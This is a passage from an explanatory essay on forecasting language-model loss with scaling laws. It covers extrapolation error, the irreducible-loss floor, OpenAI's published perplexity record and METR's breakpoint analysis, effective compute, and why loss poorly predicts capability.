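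Farseer's farthest extrapolation was to a model of 25.1 billion parameters, where its error was 0.47%. The paper describes this model as more than ten times beyond the largest scale in the fit, but it is less than five times the size of the 5.4-billion-parameter models in the paper's other test. Over six targets, some with more data instead of more parameters, Farseer's error averaged 0.50% and the Chinchilla formula's averaged 2.68%.

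These percentages make the predictions look better than they are, because they are shares of the whole loss and most of the loss is floor. Under the invented law from the previous section, L = 1.8 + 2N^(−0.35), an error of 0.5% at N = 100,000 is only 0.009. But that is a quarter of the loss above the floor, and as large as the gap between this model and one 2.3 times bigger.

A good forecast is only weak evidence for the formula behind it. In Bryant and Liu's test on the largest Chinchilla runs, Farseer and the Chinchilla formula both had typical errors below 2.5%, even though they differ on whether extra data helps every model equally. Over a short distance, almost any smooth curve that fits the edge of the data will predict the next point well. A successful forecast favours one formula only if the rivals' forecasts differ from its own by more than the scatter between repeated runs.

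### The floor in a long forecast

The further a forecast reaches, the more it depends on the irreducible loss. Take the two fits to the invented law from the previous section, in which the loss at N = 100 is 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. They predict:

| N | True loss | Forecast if the last run measured 0.02 too high | Forecast if it measured 0.02 too low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.199 | 2.219 | 2.179 | 0.040 |
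| 1,000 | 1.978 | 2.016 | 1.940 | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 1.880 | 1.929 | 1.829 | 0.100 |
| 100,000 | 1.836 | 1.891 | 1.777 | 0.114 |

At N = 100,000, the forecasts differ by three times the amount by which the true loss exceeds its floor. One forecast, 1.777, is below the true floor, so no model could reach it. The other, 1.891, is the loss that the true law gives for a model about 15 times smaller. As N grows, the power-law terms shrink towards zero and the gap between the forecasts widens towards 0.131, the difference between the two fitted floors.

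The floor also depends on what the researcher held fixed. Barkeshli and colleagues stress that the constants in a curve of loss against model size all depend on the amount of data, and those in a curve of loss against data all depend on model size. With the refitted Chinchilla constants given earlier, a model trained on 10 billion tokens can't get below a loss of 2.27, however large it is. With a trillion tokens, the limit is 1.90. A curve measured with 10 billion tokens therefore levels off far above the lowest loss possible with a trillion.

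### OpenAI's record of its own losses

Companies seldom publish the losses of their largest models, but OpenAI did in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an article by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained to predict text but have not gone through the later stages that turn them into assistants.

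Log-perplexity, which is the same as the loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each token that actually came next in a test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A score of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. The first model to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics scored about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%.

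In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted the losses of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. All the losses were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how the lines are fitted, according to the Swedish news report Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

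The slower line averages two different periods. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. After that the loss hardly moved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although nearly three years separate them. Progress in 2026 looks exceptionally fast partly because the loss had been so flat before it.

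Anthropic's record supports this reading. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR's researchers suggest that this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies measured loss on different texts, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

The break has the same statistical problem as a lower cutoff chosen by the KS rule. Fitting two lines that meet at a free date means estimating four constants from about a dozen points, and searching for the best date will produce an apparent break even in a straight trend with noise. To correct for this, a researcher could simulate many noisy records from a single straight line, find the best break in each, and count how often the slope changes as much as it did in the real data. A sevenfold change would probably pass this test, but its size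 would still be uncertain.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the record corrects for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. That could hide about two years of progress at the slower rate. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring loss per character. OpenAI also acknowledges the test sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

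### More compute or a better method

A scaling law relates loss to compute, but OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from moving along one curve, by using more compute with the same method, and how much came from a better method that shifted the curve, so that the same compute gives a lower loss.

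Suppose the loss follows

L = E + K · (s · C)^(−γ)

where C is the compute and s is the efficiency of the method, which starts at 1. Doubling s lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling C, so the loss reveals only the product, often called effective compute. The refitted Chinchilla exponents give a γ of about 0.18 when developers divide compute in the best way. Borrowing that value, and starting from a loss of 0.90, the two METR slopes imply the following growth in effective compute over a year:

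| Assumed floor | Growth at 0.022 a year | Growth at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 times | 2.9 times |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 5.4 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 16 times |

The exponent comes from another company's models and another kind of text, so the figures are only illustrative. An outsider who doesn't know the floor can't tell whether 2026 required a threefold or a sixteenfold increase in effective compute. In these figures, the earlier years look unusual rather than 2026, because effective compute grew by 40% or less a year under any of these floors.

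That fits an argument by gw (2026), in a comment in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while research results and spare compute piled up. A model known as Spud, from about March 2026, then used two years of research at once, and GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. The largest training runs take three to four months, by outside estimates, so there was time for one or more increases in scale. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" without insisting that it's true. If it is right, much of the acceleration was catching up, and progress should slow once OpenAI has used the backlog. Extending the 0.156 line assumes that something will keep replacing the backlog.

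A company with its own records can separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, using better methods. It looks up how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the new model. If they would have needed 10^26 operations, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

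But some methods help more at larger scales. In another of Davidson's invented examples, one design saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations and is four times as efficient at 10^25. Part of the 3.3-fold gain could therefore come from the larger run. To remove that part, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at equal compute is 2.5-fold.

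The smaller comparison has another advantage that Davidson doesn't dwell on. It extends the 2025 curve only 2.5 times beyond the 2025 model, to 2.5 × 10^25, while the larger one extends it ten times, to 10^26, where the floor matters more.

Patel and Han measured shifts of the curve directly by combining public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public data sets from the same years. They found that the newer data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44, or about 1.9 times a year. Models trained on different data can't fairly be compared by their loss on one fixed text, so they had to use benchmark scores, which added noise. Their figures are for 10^19 operations and could be quite different for the largest models if the gains depend on scale.

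Pachocki thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which would shift the curve again. A scaling law fitted to today's methods can predict how those methods will perform with more compute, but not how methods that nobody has invented will perform.

### Loss and capability

A correct forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model could do. GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, had roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards successful answers. If these scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the 22-point gap equals about 16 months of progress at the recent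 pace of the best models.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capabilities at Anthropic but hardly changed the loss.

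Improvements in loss and in capability sped up at different times. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, found that capabilities sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived, when OpenAI's loss was flat. A single straight line best fitted the results on the fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools. In 2026 the improvement in loss sped up, but neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a matching break. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as many steps of reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have varied in the balance between this ability and raw prediction.

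Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much capability grows without a change in loss. Ivanov used 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its base model, corrected for the tokenizer. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress didn't need a lower loss.

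The study also bears on the worry that OpenAI's newer models score better on code mainly because they train on more of it. Its result hardly changed when web text or miscellaneous text replaced code. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, or whether it would hold if companies agreed to limit pretraining. They would then have good reason to put more effort into the other stages, so the share could rise above half.

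A model's loss can be a poor measure of its ability. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be arbitrarily capable, yet it has an infinite loss on ordinary text because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Even among normal models, researchers learn which abilities go with which loss only after training them. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but this involves a second extrapolation, from loss to ability, which the scaling law does not cover.

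### What a forecast should state

At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from a log-perplexity of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, while at 0.022 a year it would take about two years and nine months. The choice of rate depends on whether the recent pace comes from a backlog, faster growth in compute or better methods, so the forecaster should state which they assume. The forecast also needs an end date, because at 0.156 a year log-perplexity would fall from 0.70 to zero in four and a half years, which would mean predicting every token of new code with certainty.

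A forecast from a scaling law should give the compute of the largest run in the fit and how many times further the prediction extends. The published errors of about half a percent come from predictions a few times, or perhaps ten times, beyond the fitted models, and are little evidence of accuracy a thousand times beyond them. The forecast should give the predicted loss under several floors that fit the data about equally well, and express the spread as a difference in compute, because a gap of only 0.05 in the loss can correspond to a model many times larger. It should also name the text and state whether the loss is per token or per character. If the forecast also predicts what the model will be able to do, that prediction needs its own evidence and error bars.
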